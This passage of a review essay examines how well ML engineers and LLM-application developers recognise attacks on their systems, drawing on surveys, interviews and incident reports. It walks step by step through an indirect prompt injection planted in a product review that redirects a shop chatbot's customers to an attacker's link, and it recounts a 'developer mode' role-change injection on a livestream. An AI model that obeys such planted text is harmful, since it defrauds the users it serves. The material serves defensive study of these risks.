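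Other answers repeat the mistakes from the interviews. Five people dismissed evasion by pointing to their training data ("training data is usually high quality"), which evasion doesn't alter. One relied on multifactor login, encryption and access controls, much like the participant in banking. Another said that several distributors stored the podcast audio the model processed, so an attacker would have to corrupt it at more than one of them. This participant seems to have overlooked that the podcast's producer could alter the audio before distribution.

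People who rated an attack as relevant tended to write about the damage it could do, while those who were unconcerned mostly described obstacles. A proper assessment needs to consider both. Of the 45 who gave a reason for taking membership inference seriously, 21 mentioned a data breach. For model stealing, eight mentioned intellectual property and five mentioned a competitor's profit. For evasion, the most common reason was the effect on the model's performance, with 11 mentions. Six people thought evasion mattered but did not consider it a security problem ("it may be a case of overfitting"). Nine called poisoning relevant without giving an argument.

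Grosse and colleagues also included an invented threat to check whether participants would worry about anything that sounded technical. In it, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, which is impossible because training only adjusts the model's parameters. (A malicious file could exploit a bug in the software that reads it, but that would be a conventional attack.) Participants rated the invented threat as significantly less relevant than every real attack, although some reported high concern about it. As a group, then, they could tell a real attack from an impossible one. Telling which real attacks apply to a particular system is harder, and the survey couldn't test that because the researchers knew too little about each participant's system to say which ratings were correct.

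### When dismissal is correct

Engineers can reasonably dismiss an attack if the attacker lacks the access it requires. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* lists the access that published attacks assume and reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, about what third parties could access in their systems. The shares below are of all 271 participants, but about a quarter skipped at least one relevant question, so the true shares may be higher.

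| Attack | What third parties must be able to do | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion using the model's parameters | Obtain the model and submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without them | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

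The most common reason for dismissing poisoning is that outsiders can't reach the training data. This seems to hold for most systems, since 71.6% of participants said third parties couldn't access theirs. But an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it. If the data comes from the web, anyone who can edit the right pages can poison it. Of the participants who reported inaccessible training data, 47.1% used no data from public sources and about 42% used at least some, including 10% who got more than three quarters of their data that way.

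Insiders are another gap in this argument. Participants described two cases of poisoning to Grosse and colleagues. In one, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. A company can also import a backdoor in a model that someone else trained, and 48.1% of the 271 practitioners adapted third-party models.

The survey also suggests that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic. In all 16 poisoning papers covered by one review, the attacker altered at least 10% of the training data. Among the 271 practitioners, 30.3% used no public data and another 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. Even the share of public data overstates an attacker's access, because when a company gets 30% of its data from the web, no one person controls all of that data.

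The comparison is harder for queries. Most of the evasion papers the researchers examined described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. The researchers treat this as a mismatch between research and practice, but an attack that takes 500 queries also works on any system with a higher limit, and 24.1% of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries or set no limit. A better reason to dismiss these attacks is that about half of practitioners allowed no queries or fewer than 100, which would stop most of the published attacks.

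All these figures come from what practitioners reported about their own systems, but they can still be used to check practitioners' judgement of attacks because the questions were simpler. The engineer who thought evasion required access to the backend, for example, knew that outsiders could query the models and so could have answered correctly. Practitioners seem less reliable on how attacks work or whether they would notice one. When the survey asked them to rate how detectable attacks would be from 1 to 100, the answers clustered so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them.

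### What real attackers do

Access makes an attack possible, but attackers also have to find it worth the effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that they usually choose cheap tricks over the calculated alterations in research papers. (A gradient tells the attacker how each small change to an input would affect the model's output.) One of their case studies describes how Facebook, whose parent company employed one of the researchers, filters spam in four layers:

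1. Is a script or bot performing the action?
2. Did the user get the account or permission legitimately?
3. Does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by acting unusually fast?
4. Does the content itself break the rules?

The classifiers that research papers typically attack are in the fourth layer. A spammer looking for a weakness by trial and error needs many queries, which the first layer is meant to stop. The spammer also needs clear feedback, which Facebook doesn't give. A blocked user can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a CAPTCHA the next. This partly supports the participant in banking, because ordinary security in front of a model can frustrate an attack on it. But few companies have defences like Facebook's, and the price model returned a prediction for every query.

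Apruzzese and colleagues also carried out the phishing study that the NIST taxonomy cites. They found 100 possible adversarial examples among pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some wrote "Passwrd". The researchers say they can't rule out calculated alterations. Their sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, crude or calculated, because the detector would have confidently passed those pages as harmless instead of marking them as uncertain.

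An engineer who dismisses evasion because criminals don't calculate gradients could end up with a detector that an attacker can fool by blurring a logo. A cybersecurity worker interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

More skilled attacks are not always very difficult either. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them as harmless, without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for every attempt, as many commercial interfaces do. Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. One of these teams was a single person, who finished on the twelfth day. Most of the contestants were security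 enthusiasts, so they were noticeably more skilled than an ordinary criminal. Still, difficulty is a weak reason for engineers to dismiss evasion when their model returns scores to anyone who queries it.

### How common are attacks?

Nobody knows how often attacks on machine learning systems happen, and public databases are little help. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and "adversarial machine learning" six. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine databases in a table updated to July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries and the smallest has 31. The totals differ so much partly because most of the databases mix attacks on AI with other things, such as unethical uses of AI or ordinary software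 flaws. Most also rely on media reports, so they miss attacks that victims didn't notice or kept quiet about.

A smaller collection of 32 AI security incidents gives a better idea of the causes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled it from published and newly collected reports in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established security and privacy practices. The researchers suggest that access control may offer some protection even against direct attacks on the AI.

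Conventional weaknesses also feature in more recent cases:

- In 2025, someone allegedly used the dashboard of an AI trading agent called AIXBT to give it fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. An OECD article on reporting AI incidents cites the case.
- In early 2026, according to Akto's *Top 10 AI Security Incidents That Defined 2025-2026*, an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. It got in through an interface that required no login and an SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping commands to a database. Akto sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in making such incidents sound alarming.
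- Hackers who breached Mexican government agencies used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of the attack, exposing about 150 GB of data. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* presents this as one of the most significant cases in a report on generative AI incidents, but the AI was the attackers' tool and not their target.

The trading agent was the only case in which someone manipulated a model's input, and even then they did it through a dashboard. These publicised cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show that evasion or model stealing is rare. But they fit the view of engineers who worry about passwords and access first.

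### Overlooked exposure or unrealistic research?

These findings may mean that engineers overlook attacks that could really happen to them. More than a third of the practitioners surveyed in 2023 let outsiders query their models and see the results, yet participants in both interview studies mistook query attacks for break-ins. Criminals have already attacked such systems. Mink and colleagues cite a case in which they evaded the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. Engineers sometimes recognise that they would have missed a threat. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), a practitioner said of data leakage through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own," after the team had gone through a structured search for threats.

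*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) claims that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It cites only one reference for this, and the incident databases are too poor to confirm it.

Alternatively, engineers may be judging the risk sensibly, and researchers may be assuming attackers with too much access. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. In 2022, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that plenty of simpler attacks already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?" Half of the 139 practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey thought an attack on their AI within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and on the available evidence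 many of them were probably right.

Whether engineers are right to dismiss an attack depends on the attack. They are usually right to dismiss large-scale data poisoning, or evasion that requires the model's parameters, because few outsiders have the necessary access. They are more often wrong about attacks that need only queries to the model, and about training data that other people handle before it reaches them.

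An engineer can also be wrong about whether an attack is possible and still have the right priorities. A small company with weak passwords and a model that nobody has much reason to fool should fix the passwords first, even if its engineer wrongly believes that evasion requires a break-in. The same mistake would be harmful at the payments company, because its engineers would spend their time guarding the servers and leave the public interface unprotected.

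## Do engineers who build on language models recognise the attacks on them?

Many people who build AI applications write or assemble software that sends text to a language model run by another company, and never train a model themselves. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these developers readily think of false or harmful answers, but much less readily of an outsider who plants text for the model to read. None of these studies gave developers an application with known weaknesses and scored what they found, so nobody knows what share of the risks they would identify.

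### A different job

Adding a language model to a product can take very little expertise. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a customised chatbot, and found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Of 200 sites checked by hand, 162 displayed a chatbot, but 37 of those chatbots didn't work, 13 of them because the owner had used up their OpenAI quota. Owners who don't notice that their chatbot has stopped answering are unlikely to be checking it for attacks.

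These developers can leave some attacks largely to the model's provider, such as poisoning of the original training data. In exchange they have to think about every piece of text that reaches the model. Take a hypothetical online shop whose chatbot answers questions about products and can look up orders:

| Text the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer |
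| Product descriptions | Shop staff |
| Reviews on the product pages | Anyone who can post a review |
| The current question | The customer |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | The customer, if the plugin accepts the history from the browser unchecked |
| Results of a web search | Whoever wrote the pages it returns |

Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking it. A visitor could forge earlier messages from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight, add instructions that appeared to come from the developer. An experienced web developer should recognise this weakness, because not trusting data from the browser is an old rule of conventional security. The reviews are harder to recognise as an entry point for an attack, because they were on the site long before the chatbot.

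### One injection, step by step

An indirect prompt injection through a review would go like this:

1. The developer writes a system prompt and lets the plugin copy the site's text into a store that the chatbot can search.
2. An attacker posts a review of a kettle. Part of it is an instruction to the model to send anyone with a faulty kettle to a "refund page", which the attacker runs.
3. The plugin's scraper visits the page, strips out the formatting and keeps all the visible text. Nothing now separates the shop's description from the attacker's review.
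4. A customer asks what to do about a faulty kettle. The plugin searches the store for matching passages and finds the review.
5. The plugin combines the system prompt, the passages and the question into one input.
6. If the model follows the planted instruction, the customer receives the attacker's link in the shop's own chat window.
7. The shop's dashboard records an ordinary question and a helpful-looking answer.

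The attack requires no break-in and no unusual behaviour from the customer. It keeps working until someone removes the review, which is difficult if the developer can't see what the model read. Fifteen of the 17 plugins scraped third-party text, and 13 of those did not show the retrieved passages in their dashboards.

Kaya and colleagues looked for real shops in this position without planting anything. They randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin, and 36 of them displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those shops' chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen gave details from the reviews, so an attacker could have reached the model through a review. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused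 to discuss customers.

### Familiar ideas that mislead

Software developers already know a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker uses an ordinary web form to send a command to a database. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the program's own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command.

A language model receives instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, with no separation between them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, therefore treats prompt injection as a risk that remains whatever product a company buys. The Record quotes the agency as saying there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate it.

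Input filtering is less reliable for the same reason. A database command has a fixed grammar, so a filter can look for specific characters and keywords. An attacker can rephrase an instruction to a language model, translate it or include it in a sincere-sounding complaint about a kettle. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, observe that earlier surveys of web security generally assume predictable processing and clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, neither of which the shop's chatbot has.

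As a partial defence, model providers train models to give the developer's system messages more authority than a user's messages or a tool's output. This helps only if the application labels each text correctly, and seven of the plugins passed scraped website text to the model as system messages. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, injected prompts made chatbots perform unrelated tasks, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the plugin labelled text incorrectly, compared with 0–25% when it labelled text correctly.

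Another common mistake is to treat the system prompt as a security boundary, either by hiding secrets in it or by relying on it to forbid things. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that adapted its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in separate code that checked each answer against fixed rules. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends the company's product for verifying such defences. Fixed rules work well when the developer knows exactly which secret to look for, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a false refund link.

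Kaya and colleagues found that stricter wording in the system prompt could effectively stop a chatbot from taking on unrelated tasks, but gave limited protection when an attacker tried to misuse the chatbot's tools. For the shop's order lookup, the developer could instruct the model to discuss only the current customer's orders, but an attacker might get the model to ignore that instruction. If the developer instead writes the lookup function to take the customer's number from the login session and ignore any number the model supplies, the function can't return another customer's order, whatever the model has read.

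*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues that developers of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that developers often instead delegate security to the model through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

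Ordinary programming habits can also leak secrets. Programmers often print settings to the console while debugging, assuming the output stays on their own machine. Agent frameworks capture that output and add it to the text the model reads, so a password printed during debugging can end up in a conversation. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and found that 80.5% of the vulnerable ones exposed information.

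### What developers mentioned in interviews

For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China who had each built at least one agent outside a company. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Thirteen had built their agents themselves or called a model provider's interface directly, and eight used platforms that require little or no code.

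One of the 28 participants raised prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to attacks on databases. That comparison misleads developers about the remedy, but it evidently helped this one see the problem. Eleven did not know of evasion or reverse engineering a model even when the interviewers asked about them directly. When asked about security and privacy, participants often talked about wrong answers, copyright or a child asking the agent how to make a bomb. These are real problems, but most can arise without an attacker.

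The researchers describe the developers as "blind to security vulnerabilities like prompt injection and evasion", but their own counts don't support so strong a claim. Eight participants recognised that someone could attack an agent with crafted prompts, presumably after the interviewers had raised the subject. One had seen it happen during a livestream, when a viewer posted a comment containing the words "developer mode" and told the animated host that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and the host began meowing.

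Zhang and colleagues also classify some sensible worries as confusion. One developer kept database passwords in a local file and feared that the agent would look for them if it couldn't finish a task any other way. The researchers count this as a concern about the model's limitations. But an attacker's instructions on a web page could also make the agent open the file, so the developer had found a security weakness and missed only that someone could exploit it deliberately.

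Ten participants assigned responsibility for such problems to platforms, model providers or users, and six added no server-side controls of their own because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. This assumption would fail at the shop, because even a perfectly secure model provider could receive the planted review from the shop's plugin.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these developers with machine learning practitioners, who they believe are broadly aware of threats. But among other studies, they cite interviews by Mink and colleagues in which nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning. So there is no good evidence that people who build on language models know less about attacks than people who train models.

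Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software from models that others have trained. They analysed 16 interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners. When asked about "AI safety", 13 of the 16 interviewees brought up harmful, biased or inappropriate output, while only five brought up malicious use, such as bypassing a model's restrictions or stealing data. The survey listed concerns for participants to rate, and 87% rated malicious use very or extremely important. The interviewees and survey participants were different people, and the word "safety" may have steered the interviews away from attacks. Still, the gap is consistent with developers recognising a threat when it is listed but not thinking of it unprompted.

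Gao and colleagues grouped the interviewees' concerns into eight types, none of which clearly covers indirect injection. Their type for malicious use covers people who abuse the software they are using, but in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have opened the application.

### The European interviews on privacy

For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems and 11 integrated AI into other products. The study covers privacy only. Participants ranked five categories of risk by urgency. Attacks that extract private information from a model came last, with an average rank of 3.28, and misuse through harmful applications, such as deepfakes, came first, with 2.72.

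That order is weak evidence of a real difference, because if all 25 people had ranked the five categories at random, the averages would have been at least this far apart about 60% of the time. The participants' reasons are more informative. Five said that such attacks are hard to carry out and uncommon, and one of them ranked the attacks last because "you need some skills to do that". Another had seen few problems in controlled environments but expected many attacks on public systems, which is a sound judgement about how access affects risk.

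The five categories did not include evasion or prompt injection, and no participant had to look for a weakness in a system. Participants also received the full interview guide beforehand, so even their answers to the opening question, about what privacy risks they saw in AI, don't show what they would have thought of without preparation.

### What developers report in public

Developers post on forums without an interviewer influencing what they say. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A trained classifier marked 312,868, or 14%, as related to security, although only about 1% contained a security keyword. Their definition of security includes accidental problems as well as attacks. The researchers read a sample of 753 posts. The most frequent issues included incompatible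 software packages and unsafe deserialization, in which loading a file can run code hidden inside it. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

Posts like these cover only what developers noticed. In one case, attackers published a version of the Ultralytics software package that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the published package looked wrong, and developers on other projects detected the mining in their own applications. A planted review leaves no comparable trace, so a lack of forum posts about planted reviews would be little evidence of how often they occur.

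### What security practitioners rank highest

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new list of the ten greatest risks to language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and by excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Data and model poisoning came fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) credits the list to hundreds of AI security experts, so it does not show which risks an ordinary developer would think of.

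The ranking also differs from the record of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. Misinformation was among the leading threats by incidents but came only seventh on the list. OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. That may be true of companies with security teams, but it can hardly explain why so few reports come from the shops whose plugins pass reviews to the model as system messages. Some injections there may go unnoticed, and victims may record others by their result, such as a data leak. Successful attacks may also be rarer than the experts believe.

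A second OWASP publication, a June 2026 report on agents, gives a different impression. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers the report. Agents have more tools than a typical chatbot, so an injection can do more with them. Yet the article opens with a conventional attack. In March 2026, someone put a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, on a public software library for three hours, and nearly 47,000 downloads followed.

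Developers can rank the risk in their own application without first settling how many incidents have occurred. The NCSC suggests assuming that an attacker could directly control any tool the model can use. For a chatbot that only answers questions about kettles, the worst case is a bad answer or a fraudulent link. If the same chatbot can issue refunds, the developer should ask what an attacker could do with the refund function.

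## Does prior exposure to adversarial machine learning help?

Engineers who have studied adversarial machine learning report more concern about attacks. There is weaker evidence that prior exposure, whether through study, work or an incident, leads to more defences. Nobody seems to have compared how accurately engineers with and without prior exposure identify which attacks threaten a particular system.

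### Concern about attacks

The largest comparison comes from a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, in which 40 people reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning and 99 did not. Grosse and colleagues asked whether respondents had taken "a lecture or intense course" in it, so a single lecture counted as knowledge but years of reading research papers did not.

The 40 people who had taken a course rated all five real attacks as more relevant to their work than the other group did. The fourth column of the table shows the chance that a random person from the first group gave a higher rating than a random person from the second, counting ties as half. If the groups didn't differ, it would be 50%.

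| Attack | Average rating, course | Average rating, no course | Chance of a higher rating with a course | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 | 64% | 0.01 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 | 65% | 0.01 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 | 65% | under 0.01 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 | 65% | under 0.01 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 | 62% | 0.02 |
| Invented threat | 0.52 | 0.15 | 55% | 0.33 |

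The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the invented threat, which suggests that people who had taken a course weren't just giving high ratings to anything technical.

The group without a course may have lower averages partly because more of them couldn't rate the attacks, rather than because they were less concerned. Participants could answer that they didn't know or didn't understand the scenario, and the researchers assigned numbers to replies without a rating too. At least some of those numbers must have been negative, because a four-point scale alone can't produce averages as low as 0.15 with so wide a spread (a standard deviation of 1.79).

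Training in security is another possible explanation. Going by the percentages in the paper, about 25 of the 40 had also taken a course in security, compared with about 23 of the 99. That leaves only about 15 people who had studied adversarial machine learning but not security. Their ratings would be the most informative about engineers with no security background, but the researchers don't report them separately.

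Participants who had taken a general machine learning course also gave higher ratings, and the difference was statistically significant for evasion and membership inference. The differences for the other real attacks were similar in size but not statistically significant. Only 25 participants had not taken such a course, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Exposure through work gave mixed results. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as significantly more relevant than the other participants did. But people who had seen someone circumvent their AI systems were not significantly more concerned about any attack. This is weak evidence about the effect of experiencing an attack on machine learning, because only five of the 24 people who reported an incident described such an attack.

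People who had taken a course considered the attacks more relevant than the others did, but they had not experienced more incidents and did not think an attack in the next 12 months was significantly more likely.

### The survey of 12 professionals

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports that concern about adversarial attacks is associated with a background in security but not in machine learning. The study compared the answers of 12 professionals with six measures of their background and counts three of the six results as significant, but none of the three is reliable.

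Participants rated how relevant security is to machine learning in general, not how concerned they were about attacks on their own systems. Four chose "extremely relevant", seven "moderately relevant" and one "relevant".

The paper also reports the probability of each exact survey result as its p-value. Seven of the 12 respondents had an education in security, and there are 792 ways to pick 7 people out of 12. In 28 of them, the answers divide between the two groups exactly as they did in the survey, which gives the paper's figure of 28/792 = 0.035. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers meant to use, also counts every other division that is equally or less likely. That brings the total to 57 and the p-value to 57/792 = 0.07.

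The same calculation for the other five comparisons, using the counts printed in the paper, gives these results:

| Background | Figure in the paper | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Machine learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |

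A common correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Only the reported 0.001 for privacy education would pass, but it is an arithmetic error. The paper's formula gives 0.177, which is again the probability of a single division, not a p-value. All six exact p-values are above 0.05, so none is significant even without the correction.

The answers don't clearly support the claim that security education raises concern either. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. Three of the four people with a machine learning education chose it, compared with one of the eight without, although the paper labels that table with the number of a different question. Twelve people are too few to show that security education lowers concern.

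### Defences

Grosse and colleagues also asked what participants' organisations did to secure their AI, and counted the measures from 0 to 7. Participants who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning averaged 3.45, and the others 2.72. The p-value for this difference is 0.0024 in the paper's text but 0.05 in its appendix, and only the appendix figure fits the test statistic printed beside it. The result is therefore borderline, and it was one of nine comparisons between these two groups.

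Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with attacks on machine learning. The list of measures included documentation, guidelines, incident response and having a human in the loop. A company could have all of these in place without having done anything about evasion. The question was also about the organisation, so people who had taken a course may just have known more about what their employer did.

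Having experienced an incident, expecting one, and having run models in production for longer also predicted the number of defensive measures. Incidents were therefore associated with more measures but not with more concern. An incident might lead a company to write a response plan regardless of how concerned its engineers are about poisoning.

### Which comes first?

Grosse and colleagues compare the link between knowledge and concern to a chicken-and-egg problem. Learning about attacks may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn about them.

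Suppose 30 of 100 engineers are worried about attacks. Half of the worried engineers and a fifth of the others take a course that changes nobody's mind. That makes 15 worried participants and 14 unworried ones, so 52% of participants are worried. Of the 71 engineers who didn't take the course, 15 are worried, or 21%. A survey would show a large difference in concern even though the course had no effect.

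People's jobs may explain both their knowledge of attacks and their concern about them. A company that filters malware has to worry about attackers, and it may hire people who have studied attacks or send its staff on courses. Recruiting participants partly through an online community for attack-testing software may also contribute to the link between knowledge and concern, because people there are probably both better informed and more concerned than most.

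### Accuracy

In 15 drawing interviews, Bieringer and colleagues found no strong relation between participants' prior education and their ability to reason about attacks. They give two participants as examples. The only one who reported completing lectures on adversarial machine learning thought an attacker would have to get past Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data. The computer vision specialist, who had studied neither security nor adversarial machine learning, described model stealing correctly.

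These two cases show that a course doesn't guarantee good reasoning and that people can reason well without one, but they don't show that courses make no difference. The first participant's background is also puzzling, because they reported no lectures, seminars or self-study in machine learning itself.

Fourteen participants described their education, and five of them reported some study of adversarial machine learning. Judging by the answers quoted in the paper, one of these five mistook an attack on machine learning for a conventional attack, as did at least three of the other nine. This difference is small, and the sample is too small to show much. Even if none of the five and four of the nine had made the mistake, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

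Hardly anyone in the study had much exposure to adversarial machine learning. After the interviews, participants rated their familiarity with six attacks. Most had only heard of the common ones, and only one person claimed to know any attack well enough to write down its mathematical formulation, and only for evasion. The study therefore compares people who had a little exposure with people who had less. Nearly all of them knew machine learning. Participants averaged 6.64 correct answers out of 8 on a quiz where guessing would yield 2.66. General knowledge of machine learning was evidently not enough to prevent the mistakes.

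The interviews by Mink and colleagues give a better idea of what people remember from a course. Three of the 21 participants had encountered adversarial machine learning at university, all in master's programmes. Two described teaching that relied heavily on research papers, and the third had "two or three lectures regarding data privacy" within a data science course. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a concrete defence. In the survey, people who had taken a course reported slightly more security measures, but they only had to tick items such as documentation, so the two findings are compatible.

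More casual exposure can leave similar gaps. The banking data scientist who relied on the security team to stop attacks on the models had learned about the subject from podcasts, which went into more detail on the hacking than on the models.

One participant in these interviews, a data scientist and defence contractor with six years' experience, had encountered attacks at work and said the team worried about them "because we see it all the time". No other participant recalled being assigned a task that explicitly involved adversarial machine learning. Even in defence, clients often didn't ask for protection against attacks, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the attacks were real. The suppliers' engineers would reply that they had once read a paper about such attacks.

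The contractor took the attacks more seriously than people who had only read about them, but daily contact with attacks may not be the reason. The contractor also often read research papers and was the only participant with colleagues who were experts in machine learning security. The interviewers did not test whether the contractor could find weaknesses in a system.

### The nearest scored experiments

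*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) did compare accuracy across levels of education and experience, but in conventional security. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. All attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to assess 30 software vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. They judged, for instance, whether an attacker could attack over a network or needed physical access, what privileges the attack required, and whether a user had to do something first. The researchers compared the answers with official assessments by the experts who maintain the scoring system used in the study.

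People with security training or experience were more accurate than the untrained students. The professionals, who typically had six years in the field, had no clear advantage over the security students. A person's mix of skills mattered more than years of experience or formal education. Allodi and colleagues suggest that experts may do little better than novices when a problem is new and their usual rules don't apply.

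If this carries over to machine learning, exposure should help, but a security veteran may not be far ahead of a recent graduate. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the researchers didn't assign participants to groups at random and the two groups of students came from different universities. Participants also assessed vulnerabilities that others had already found, which resembles judging an attacker's access but leaves out thinking of the attack and locating its entry point.

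Researchers have also tested how well people detect attacks on machine learning, but without comparing participants by prior exposure. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports a test in which 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies searched for poisoned examples in a standard set of small images. They caught 91.67% of the examples in which only the label was false, but did far worse when the attacker had altered only the image. Years of labelling images may teach people to spot a truck labelled as a cat, but a subtly altered truck with the correct label shows few visible signs of tampering.

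*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports a test of 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning, split into three groups of five that each used a different tool. The groups correctly identified 97%, 80% and 8% of the poisoned classifiers. Because the results differed so much between tools, a study of prior exposure would have to give every participant the same tool.

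### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could first give engineers with different amounts of exposure the same unfamiliar system, such as the payments company's fraud classifier, and score the threats they list against an expert list. This would show whether engineers with more exposure are more accurate, but researchers would have to assign exposure at random to learn whether it caused the difference.

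Researchers could recruit engineers with no security background and little knowledge of these attacks, and check that knowledge with a short test rather than rely on self-reports. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), an experiment on finding conventional threats, acknowledges that people recruited online can claim expertise without evidence. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would study real attacks, while the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated topic such as faster training. If some participants already have relevant experience, researchers can divide them evenly between the groups. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), a test of 30 developers using coding assistants, did this with security experts.

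Three months later, everyone would examine the fraud classifier. Two specialists would already have listed its threats and two others would have checked the list, much as in the 2024 experiment. That experiment also excluded from its task the example threat from its instructional video, so that nobody could score by copying it. The markers would not know what each participant had studied. They would calculate both recall and precision, in case the course only taught people to list more threats.

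The researchers would measure concern separately, before the course and again three months later, and record any defences the engineers had added to their own systems. Random assignment would show whether exposure causes concern. To test whether concern leads to exposure, the researchers could then make the course optional for the second group and see whether those who were more worried at the start were more likely to take it.

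The study would need about 126 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement in recall at the usual 0.05 level, assuming recall varies between engineers with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each of the two groups would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63 people. The total is smaller than the 139 who filled in the survey, but each participant would have to give up several hours instead of a few minutes. Detecting a 5-point improvement would require about 500 people in total.

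## What do courses, labs and hacking exercises change?

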